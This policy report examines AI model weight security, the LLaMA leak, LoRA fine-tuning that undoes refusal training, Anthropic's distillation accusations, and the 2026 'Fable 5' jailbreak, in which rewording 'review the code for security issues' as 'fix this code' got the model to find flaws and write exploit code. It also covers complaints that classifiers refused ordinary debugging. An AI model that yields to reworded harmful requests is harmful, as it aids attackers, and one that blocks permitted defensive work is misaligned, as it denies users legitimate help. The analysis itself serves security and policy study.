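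LeCun said more about Llama 2 than about the leaked model, and did not explain how the vetting had failed or what Meta had done about the copies. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (LeCun, 2023), he argued for openness in general because more people can test an open model and American companies will improve their models faster than adversaries can build on them. At the same hearing, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubted that this argument held for powerful models. He preferred access through an API because the developer can then set rules for users, as OpenAI did when it kept Chinese developers off ChatGPT.

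### What people did with the leaked model

The senators feared that criminals would use LLaMA for spam, fraud, malicious software, harassment and invasions of privacy, but they had much less to report about what had already happened. They cited people who used the model to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers built on LLaMA and soon withdrew because it gave false and troubling answers. The Tinder users were a nuisance, but Alpaca was not really evidence of harm from the leak, because Meta had intended university researchers to have the model and the researchers shut the chatbot down themselves. Oremus and Nix mention uses that ranged from drug discovery to sexually explicit chatbots.

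Vipul Ved Prakash, the head of the AI company Together, told VentureBeat that spammers would not bother with LLaMA because they had much cheaper methods. He saw "little to zero supporting evidence" of harm to society from AI. LeCun likewise told the Senate that open language models had been around for three years without the feared harm. Both men had a stake in open models, and Prakash's company was building one with a copy of LLaMA's training data. Still, three months after the leak, the senators had not named any fraud or cyberattack involving LLaMA.

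The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because neither Meta nor anyone else could see what people did with the copies. A criminal who wrote scam emails with LLaMA at home would have left no record with the company. Investigators would have had to find the criminal and then work out which model had written the emails. The leak seems to have caused no large, visible disaster, but nobody can say how much small-scale misuse it made easier.

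### What the holder of a copy can do

A model's weights are a set of files. Copying them leaves the originals in place, so the owner may not notice. Anyone with a copy can run the model using widely available software and suitable hardware, and the prompts and answers stay on their machine. In the Mythos case, Anthropic or its vendor may have logs to search, but after a leak the developer has no logs of how the copies are used.

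Next, the holder can change the model. LLaMA hardly needed this step because Meta had not trained it to refuse much. In the senators' example, ChatGPT declined to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son who urgently needs money, but LLaMA wrote it. Llama 2's chat version was a better test because Meta had trained it extensively to refuse. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) trained it further to follow harmful instructions. They left the model's original numbers unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones. With one graphics processor and less than $200, they cut the refusal rate to about 1% on two sets of harmful requests, while the model kept its general ability.

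A jailbreaker has to find a prompt that works and may have to find another when the developer fixes the weakness. Someone who retrains a copy of the model only has to do it once, and the copy then complies with ordinary requests. The developer can't correct that copy, and its holder can share it with people who don't know how to retrain a model.

A leaked copy stays at the ability it had on the day of the leak unless the holder improves it, and running a large model takes expensive hardware. People could run LLaMA's smaller versions at home, but a leading model of 2026 might need a rack of specialised chips. That would stop most hobbyists from running it, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group.

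### How well developers guard their weights

In 2024 the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, which sets out five security levels for judging protection against theft. Each level is defined by the strongest kind of attacker that the developer could probably stop. The attackers' resources listed below are upper limits for a single operation.

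| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their normal operations | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies, when the theft is a top priority | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

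RAND's report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular, a security company whose head co-wrote the report. They include bribing or threatening staff and breaking into computers. RAND recommends, among other measures, storing the weights in a few closely monitored places and reducing the number of people who can access them. A speaker in *Security*, a FAR.AI talk about data centres and model weights, says that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expects this to become rarer.

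The same speaker notes that no company publicly states which level it meets, so outsiders have to estimate. Anthropic has described its measures in other terms, saying in May 2025 that it had adopted more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. One of them limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, which would give Anthropic more time to notice. The stated aim is closest to level 3 on RAND's scale, but Anthropic did not claim to stop state agencies.

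Level 5 remains a goal. The first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, describes security that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the world's most capable agencies. Developers also have to protect the techniques behind a model, which RAND argues in a later report are much harder to contain than the weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and the minds of employees.

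No developer has publicly confirmed that anyone stole the weights of a leading closed model, but this is only mildly reassuring. The public knows about the LLaMA leak because whoever leaked the model wanted others to have it. A state agency that stole a model would keep quiet, and the developer might never find out. If the developer did find out, it might tell a regulator but not the public.

### Copying a model through its answers

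A company without a model's weights can still copy part of the model's ability by distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's answers. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges.

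| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it wanted | How Anthropic says it traced the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replacements for politically sensitive questions | Data attached to the requests led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, data analysis, vision, and the ability to use tools and operate a computer | Data attached to the requests matched senior employees' public profiles |
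| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, and the use and coordination of tools | Request data and infrastructure pointed to the company, and the timing fitted its published product plans |

About four-fifths of the total came from MiniMax, and less than 1% from DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Each account averaged about 700 exchanges with Claude, which would not look strange for a busy programmer. Anthropic says it noticed the campaigns because coordinated accounts sent huge numbers of similar prompts, concentrated on the abilities most useful for training. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns.

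Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the developers got around this by using resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts and replace any account Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

Some of the prompts were designed to get more than finished answers. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed response and write it out step by step, which gives a new model examples of how to work through a problem. Other prompts had Claude score answers against a set of criteria, and a developer can use those scores in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

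Anthropic gave specific details but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check how it identified the companies. The post includes no reply from any of the three. Anthropic also had a policy interest in the subject, since it supports American limits on chip exports to China. It argued that Chinese developers' rapid progress depends significantly on American models and therefore does not prove the limits have failed. Its exchange counts don't settle that argument, because they measure only how much the developers collected. They don't show how much the models improved as a result or what the developers achieved on their own.

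Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the original. This is plausible, because a developer who wants useful training data has little reason to include refusals. But the new developer can train in restrictions of its own choosing. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek was probably collecting replacements for politically sensitive questions to steer its models away from censored topics.

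People disagree about whether to call this theft. Lichtenberg (2026) treats the accusation as part of a long debate over where standard industry practice ends and fraud begins. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate method. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) describes the alleged wrong as a violation of Anthropic's terms of service. If Anthropic's allegations are true, the fraudulent accounts are the clearest offence. It is harder to say that the developers stole Claude's abilities, since Anthropic still has them and Claude gave the answers in response to requests.

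Anthropic has been on the other side of a similar dispute. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had sued over its use of their books. The judge had ruled that training a model on books could be lawful but that downloading pirated copies to build a library was not. His distinction between how a company gets material and what it learns from it would also suit the distillation case. Using false accounts would be wrong, but whether a model may learn from another model's answers would remain open. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic's customers agree not to use Claude this way, and people who buy a book usually make no such promise.

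### Why open-weight models set the baseline

A leak increases the danger only to the extent that the stolen model can do things that open-weight models, which anyone can already download and retrain, cannot. If an open-weight model writes scam emails as well as the stolen one, the leak doesn't help fraudsters write them. Companies later began to use the same comparison when scoring jailbreaks.

Christopher Manning, then director of Stanford's AI laboratory, said in VentureBeat that he did not think LLaMA's release was an unacceptable risk. The largest LLaMA model had roughly 60 billion weights, compared with 20 billion for GPT-NeoX, which a volunteer group had already published, and 175 billion or more for the largest closed models. He also pointed to Falcon, a better model from an institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates, and concluded that LLaMA's release had made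 little difference to the spread of such models.

Falcon, however, came out almost three months after the leak. In March 2023 the right comparison was with GPT-NeoX, and LLaMA was clearly better. Manning's argument therefore shows only that LLaMA's advantage was short-lived. Other developers also might not have published their models so soon if LLaMA had not already been circulating, though nobody can settle that now.

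The gap between a stolen model and freely available ones matters more for a leading closed model. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. If that still held, a thief who stole a new closed model would have a few months in which it was clearly better than anything free. A group that had already chosen a target could do a lot in that time. The lag in a particular field can also be longer than the average for general ability. Anthropic expected other developers to need six to twelve months to match the hacking skill of Mythos Preview, and some of them would not publish their weights.

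Distillation complicates comparisons with freely available models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have all published weights, so anything their models learned from Claude may now be available to everyone. A developer could then truthfully say that a jailbreak of its own model gives attackers nothing new, even if the free models had learned the ability from that developer's models. The comparison would be right about the harm of the latest jailbreak but would miss the harm done by the earlier copying.

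## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak and the US export order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. The government acted after researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to find software flaws that it had at first refused to look for. Anthropic replied that weaker models, one of them free to download, could find the same flaws, so the jailbreak gave attackers no new abilities. The government withdrew the order on 30 June without publishing the evidence behind it.

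| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few vetted partners |
| 9–12 June | The jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claims to have got past Fable 5's safeguards; the government learns of Amazon's report |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues its order, and Anthropic shuts down both models for all users |
| 15 June | Security experts publish an open letter against the order |
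| 26 June | The department lets named organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with an additional classifier |

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to Project Glasswing partners. Fable 5 had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied. In the month before the release, the company moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on its safeguards.

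Those safeguards were meant to restrict substantial hacking capabilities. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system.

Anthropic decides what Fable may do partly based on what other models can do. In the list of requests that Anthropic published after the model's return, repairing a simple flaw is benign, but finding a flaw is high-risk if other widely available models would miss it. Anthropic also blocks exploits, because an attacker can develop an attack from a public report of a flaw or from its patch.

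These tasks are hard to separate because asking a model to repair a file also means asking it to find what is wrong. A request to check a file reads the same whether the file contains a beginner's mistake or one only an expert would spot, so a classifier can't tell from the request alone which kind of help it is allowing. It can also check the answer, but then it has to estimate how hard the mistake was to find.

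Anthropic deals with this uncertainty by widening the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose. The classifier then misses fewer harmful requests but raises more false alarms.

Broad classifiers also catch harmless requests. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5 handed over to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. That average includes the many people who never mention security, so programmers and defenders probably ran into the classifiers more often. Anthropic accepted the same tradeoff in biology, launching with a very broad classifier because, it later explained, waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It has since rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it to let more harmless questions through.

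### How the order came about

Some users complained that Fable 5 refused too much, while others, including Pliny the Liberator, claimed to have bypassed its safeguards. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* says that reports from Amazon and another, unnamed researcher had alarmed the administration. That researcher may have been Pliny. Officials' accounts focus on Amazon or on a single "trusted partner".

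According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials that Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to get information useful for cyberattacks. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor, with $13 billion committed, and its main supplier of computing. Its warning is more credible because it had good reason to avoid harming Anthropic, though the two companies also compete. One of Politico's sources suggested that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon declined to give details of its talks with officials.

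Accounts of what happened on Friday 12 June differ. Fortune (2026) reports that after Jassy's call the administration demanded that Anthropic either fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company. Another official told Politico, as relayed by IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". But a source on Anthropic's side told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and gave no further explanation.

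Both sides may be telling part of the truth. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with senior officials that Amazon had found only a narrow bypass, so at some point that day he knew what the complaint was. The company may still have had no warning before Friday that the government considered Fable 5 a threat to national security. The order came at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after a 90-minute deadline would have run out, so there was some time to talk in between.

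Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order as a letter to Amodei. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, says the order forbade Anthropic to give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Bloomberg noted that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The two reports suggest that the letter named a danger but offered no facts to support it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) makes the same complaint and adds that the government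 had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The order therefore covered foreigners living in the country and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in time, so all of them had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

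The letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for something the general rules allow without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department regularly sends such letters to American chip companies about particular customers in China. Applying one to every foreign national in the world was unprecedented. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, confirmed to a House committee in July that no other departments had reviewed the decision and said the procedure did not require such a review.

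### What Amazon's researchers did

Amazon did not publish its research, so the public knows the method from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security. Anthropic sent her the paper and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she appears to be the only outside expert to have read it. She doesn't name the researchers, but Kahn (2026) identifies them as Amazon's.

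The researchers collected open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and wrote new code with deliberate flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Claude Opus to "review the code for security issues", and Fable 5 refused. When they asked the models to "fix this code" instead, Fable 5 complied, and the researchers turned its output, in several manual steps, into scripts that test whether a patch works.

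According to Anthropic, the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and in one case produced code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Moussouris mentions only test scripts. They could be describing the same thing, since a script that checks whether a patch has fixed a vulnerability may do so by trying to exploit it. An attacker could run the same script on an unpatched program.

On 12 June, Anthropic described the finding as a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities and said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. It did not mention the exploit code. Its 30 June post did, but placed the whole finding inside the safety margin and called it routine defensive work. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own list, which puts exploit development among the high-risk tasks that Fable should refuse. Anthropic could answer that the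 rule is not meant for a demonstration that every other model can write. But while it makes that kind of exception for finding flaws, its list has no similar exception for exploits.

Whether the technique was a jailbreak depends on the definition. Fable 5 refused a request, then did much the same work when the researchers reworded it. That counts as a jailbreak under the broad definition many researchers use. Moussouris says it was not a bypass, because defenders ask models to fix code, explain the fix and write tests every day. Anthropic came to call it a minor jailbreak.

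### How weaker models did on the same flaws

Anthropic then tested other models on the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. The results below are Anthropic's own. It said that "many less capable models" found the vulnerabilities but named only three of those models, so others not listed below may have found them too.

| Model | Developer | Found the same vulnerabilities | Reproduced the single exploit |
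|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.7 | Moonshot AI | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | Not stated | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | Not stated | Yes |

The exploit results are more striking because every model Anthropic tried succeeded, including Haiku 4.5, which is small and cheap. If the results are right, anyone could already get the most alarming output in Amazon's report. Anthropic also said on 12 June that other public models found the vulnerabilities without a bypass.

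Anthropic had an interest in this outcome and left out much of what a reader would need to check it. The company did not say how many attempts each model made, what the prompts were, or whether the testers pointed the models to the faulty code, which makes a flaw much easier to find.

Outsiders agreed with the conclusion but added little independent testing of these particular flaws. CyberScoop reports that the security experts who signed the open letter of 15 June said other commercial and open-source models could reproduce the findings, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Kimi 2.7. Moussouris, who also signed, says her colleagues had not read the paper. Their claim must rest on their general experience with such models, which is some evidence, since they use them for this work. Moussouris had read the paper and later wrote that other leading models would find the same bugs,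 but she did not describe running them. Amazon's researchers also tried their prompts on Opus, which could help settle the question, but Moussouris does not report the results.

The retests show that these flaws were easy to find, but not whether "fix this code" would also have got Fable 5 to find hard ones. Amazon's researchers used known and planted flaws, a sensible way to check a safeguard because they knew the right answers in advance. But a hostile user would submit code whose flaws nobody had found yet. By Anthropic's standard, a jailbreak becomes worrying once it lets Fable reliably find kinds of flaws that no other model can. Anthropic said the reported technique exposed no such ability, but it published no test of the technique on harder code. It may have run one, or other classifiers may have caught the attempt.

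A senior White House official said that the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, had verified Amazon's findings, according to a Politico report relayed by the entertainment site We Got This Covered. If so, the agency confirmed that the technique worked, which Anthropic did not dispute. It is unclear from the remark whether the agency compared Fable 5 with other models.

### The new classifier and its false alarms

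Anthropic considered the finding minor but trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but too little detail to help an attacker.

The figure is for one technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would work against different wording or a user who splits the job into smaller pieces. Anthropic didn't give the number of trials. It also published no measurement of the fix's side effects, saying only that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic lists debugging and the repair of simple flaws as benign, permitted uses, so the fix blocks some of the work that the company most wants to allow.

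Moussouris had predicted in June that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. If Anthropic's figure is right, the fix does block the behaviour, but she was right that it would also hamper defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she points out that defenders do routine coding and debugging every day, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so the public model is the best they can get. She also argues that every American developer now has a reason to make its safeguards oversensitive, to avoid an order of its own. She offers no measurements either, and only Anthropic could say how many requests the new classifier wrongly blocks.

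### CAISI's verdict and the terms for lifting the order

The Commerce Department tests leading AI models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The public knows CAISI's conclusions only through Anthropic. Nobody has said publicly when or how CAISI ran the tests, or whether it looked at Amazon's technique in particular.

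The timing of CAISI's tests matters because officials also cited CAISI in defence of the order. Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. If CAISI had judged the original safeguards extraordinarily strong before 12 June, its work was an odd basis for a recall, though it may have judged them strong overall and still thought the gap Amazon found was dangerous. If it tested them afterwards, the order must have relied on something else.

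The government may have seen the safeguards before the release. According to a Reuters report carried by teiss, a person close to Anthropic said the company had worked with the government to test Fable 5 and had received its approval to deploy it. The government has not confirmed this. Anthropic said in its statement only that the US government took part in the red-teaming.

The Commerce Department published no conditions for lifting the order. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask what criteria he would use and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also requested the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard. They asked for answers by 26 June.

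On that day Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it had made "significant progress" with the government. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department had evaluated the "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the models would end up with the wrong users, and found appropriate safeguards in place. Reddie (2026) reports that a list of trusted organisations could use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Mythos 5 therefore came back before the public model, Fable 5, even though it has fewer safeguards. This makes sense if the government worried mainly about who had access, since Anthropic knows who uses Mythos 5 but cannot know much about the hundreds of millions of people who had used Fable 5.

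Four days later the department withdrew the whole order. Lutnick, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models. The word "now" suggests that something had changed, most likely the new classifier and Anthropic's promises, but he didn't say how much either influenced the decision.

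In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity (The Straits Times, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*).

Anthropic's version is more specific. Before the company broadly releases a model that advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give chosen government partners early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to help them test both. It will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the safeguards it builds in response, and share its reports on attackers before publishing them. It also promised computing power and dedicated teams for joint research, and work on a voluntary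 industry-wide standard.

Neither version clearly gives the government a veto. Anthropic committed to testing before release but did not promise to wait for approval. Lutnick's reference to "releases" could mean more than that. Neither side announced a penalty for breaking the promises. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay outside the voluntary testing process in the president's executive order of 2 June, which makes that process less than fully voluntary.

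### Whether the finding justified the order

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, publicly defended the order the next day. He wrote that a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused". He found this inconsistent with Anthropic's reputation for caring about safety.

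Sacks had a point. Anthropic had warned for months about what models of this class could do, and had released one to the public relying on its safeguards. Within three days, a tester got past one of them by rewording a request. Moussouris herself found the technique easy, according to Kahn. An intelligence service that discovered a more serious version would keep it secret, so a government that waited for proof of Mythos-level misuse might wait too long. Asking a company to close a known gap within days is also a modest demand, and Anthropic closed this one in less than three weeks, at least for this technique.

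A ban on foreign use is an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because anyone can type one, including an American criminal. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports another worry, that China could copy the model by distillation, which doesn't require a jailbreak. A nationality rule would not do much about that either, because the Chinese developers whom Anthropic accused in February of distilling Claude had allegedly used fraudulent accounts. Stopping them would take a complete shutdown. The order did lead to one in practice, though the administration never said it wanted Americans to lose access.

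One objection to the order is that the jailbreak finding was narrow and, if Anthropic's retests are right, offered no capability gain. Another is that the government left comparable models alone. According to CyberScoop, the signatories of the open letter noted that the order did not cover OpenAI's similar tools for finding and patching flaws. Defenders also lost both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Glasswing partners who had nothing to do with the jailbreak and were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems. Moussouris, who once helped renegotiate international controls on hacking software, argued that attackers would turn to open-weight and foreign models that American export rules do not cover.

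Anthropic's broader warning was that recalls over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases. This assumed that the government would treat every developer alike, but the Commerce Department did not, and releases continued. OpenAI, though, limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised as "the government picking the customers". The order seems to have made launches slower and more dependent on officials' consent.

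Critics also objected to how the government made the decision. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who thinks some AI exports may deserve restriction, told CyberScoop that the decision lacked clear rules and questioned whether hostility towards Anthropic had driven it. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Nothing published proves that this dispute influenced the order. The government lifted the order within three weeks in exchange for a classifier and some cooperation, which is mild evidence that hostility was not the motive.

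On the published facts, Amazon's finding justified a prompt repair and a test of how far the technique could go, but not a recall. The two sides had no agreed way of judging severity, which Anthropic acknowledged when it wrote that governments had no standard for when to act. Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others before the models were available again.

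### What neither side showed

The public still can't check the main claims. The government did not release any evaluation by CAISI or the National Security Agency, or its letter of 12 June, although reporters saw copies of the letter. Its case depended on Fable 5 being able to do something for a foreign intelligence service that GPT-5.5 could not, but it never explained what that was. It may have had classified reasons, and the four members of Congress offered to hear them in a closed session.

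Anthropic withheld less, but readers still have to take much of its account on trust. It shared Amazon's paper with one expert it chose, and it published the retest results without the prompts or the number of attempts. It gave the new classifier's block rate but not its false alarm rate. Amazon could have settled several of these points by publishing its paper, which seems low-risk because the code contained only known or planted flaws and Anthropic says it now blocks the technique. The most useful missing evidence is a test of "fix this code" on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, with the original safeguards in place. Anthropic and CAISI both had the access needed to run this test, but neither has published one.

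## Rating how serious a jailbreak is

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government had no common scale for rating how serious the jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was. Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in early July, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November. Both base their ratings mainly on how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond the tools available at the time, so the same answer from a jailbroken model can be rated serious one year and insignificant a few years later.

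### What software scores measure

Security teams already use a shared measure, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), to rate the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. The scorer answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over the internet, whether they need an account first, whether a victim has to click on something, and how much the attacker could then read, change or shut down. The base score assumes a reasonable worst case and stays the same over time, though optional scores can adjust it to circumstances. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains the system, so a software company and its customers interpret a score in roughly the same way.

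Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article, describes Anthropic's scale as explicitly modelled on CVSS. It argues that people need such a scale to rank problems they will never fully solve. The article cites a proof published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. A severity scale has to measure how hard the remaining prompts are to find and whether the answers would be useful to an attacker, which the proof doesn't cover.

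CVSS is unsuitable for rating jailbreaks because it measures damage to the flawed system and whatever that system connects to. A jailbreak instead harms the people whose software the attacker goes on to attack with the chatbot's help. A typical jailbreak would score zero, because it doesn't let the attacker read, change or shut down anything on the developer's servers. Software flaws also tend to behave the same way each time, whereas a jailbreak may work on one try in ten and produce answers of uneven quality. And an answer gives an attacker little extra help if a free tool can provide the same thing.

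An earlier scoring system dealt with some of this. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, uses the formula

$$\text{score} = 10 \times (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3S + 0.3F)$$

where $V$ is the share of tested companies whose models the technique defeats, $M$ is the share of tested models, $S$ is the share of subjects to which an attacker can adapt it, and $F$ is how faithfully the answers deliver what the attacker asked for. In 0DIN's example, a technique works on three of five companies, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with an average fidelity of 80%, and scores 6.95. But nothing in the formula depends on whether the answers are new to the attacker. A technique that got every model to repeat textbook material faithfully, in every subject tested, would score 10.

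CVSS also shows the risk of relying on severity scores alone. Resilient Cyber reports that American federal agencies long used the base scores to set deadlines for repairs, until a directive from CISA, the government's civilian cyber defence agency, replaced them with a method that gives more weight to circumstances. The base score does not reflect whether anybody is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. The article cites research that found choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random.

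### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic's scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores.

Capability gain is how far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have, such as vulnerability scanners and public collections of exploits. The top score, 4, is for expert-level answers, or answers that greatly speed up an expert's work, if misuse would have severe consequences. The score is lower if the technique mixes sound and worthless results that only an expert can tell apart, because the attacker still needs expertise to use them.

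Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0. Anthropic includes breadth because an attacker can reuse a broad technique against many targets, and because a broad technique is more likely to cover all the steps of an attack that has several.

Ease of weaponisation measures how much work it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. Discoverability measures how easily a hostile person could learn the technique. A technique that is public, or practically public because it is obvious, gets the highest discoverability score. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

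Anthropic distinguishes capability gain, which concerns skill at hacking, from ease of weaponisation, which concerns skill at handling language models. One jailbreak might give an expert hacker a great deal of help but work only for someone who can coax a model through fifty retries. Another might work for anyone on the first attempt but produce only a script that a beginner could have found online.

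If the assessor gives a zero for capability gain, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known the technique is. Otherwise the sum gives a provisional level, which the assessor may raise but never lower. One reason Anthropic gives for raising it is a single output dangerous enough to need a response by itself, such as a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. Others are a weakness the developer can't fix soon and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with other open findings.

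Adding up the scores makes more sense than it may seem. The danger from a jailbreak is closer to a product than a sum, since a technique that doubles an attacker's reach and works on twice as many tasks is roughly four times as bad. But Anthropic describes its scale as logarithmic in spirit, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities behind them:

$$\log(G \times B \times E \times D) = \log G + \log B + \log E + \log D$$

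Here $G$, $B$, $E$ and $D$ stand for the real gain, breadth, ease and discoverability. On this reading, which is an interpretation and not Anthropic's own derivation, the special rule for zero gain is necessary. A technique that scores 0 for breadth still works on one target, and one that scores 0 for discoverability is hard to get, so both still pose some danger. A jailbreak with zero capability gain adds nothing, so the product should be zero.

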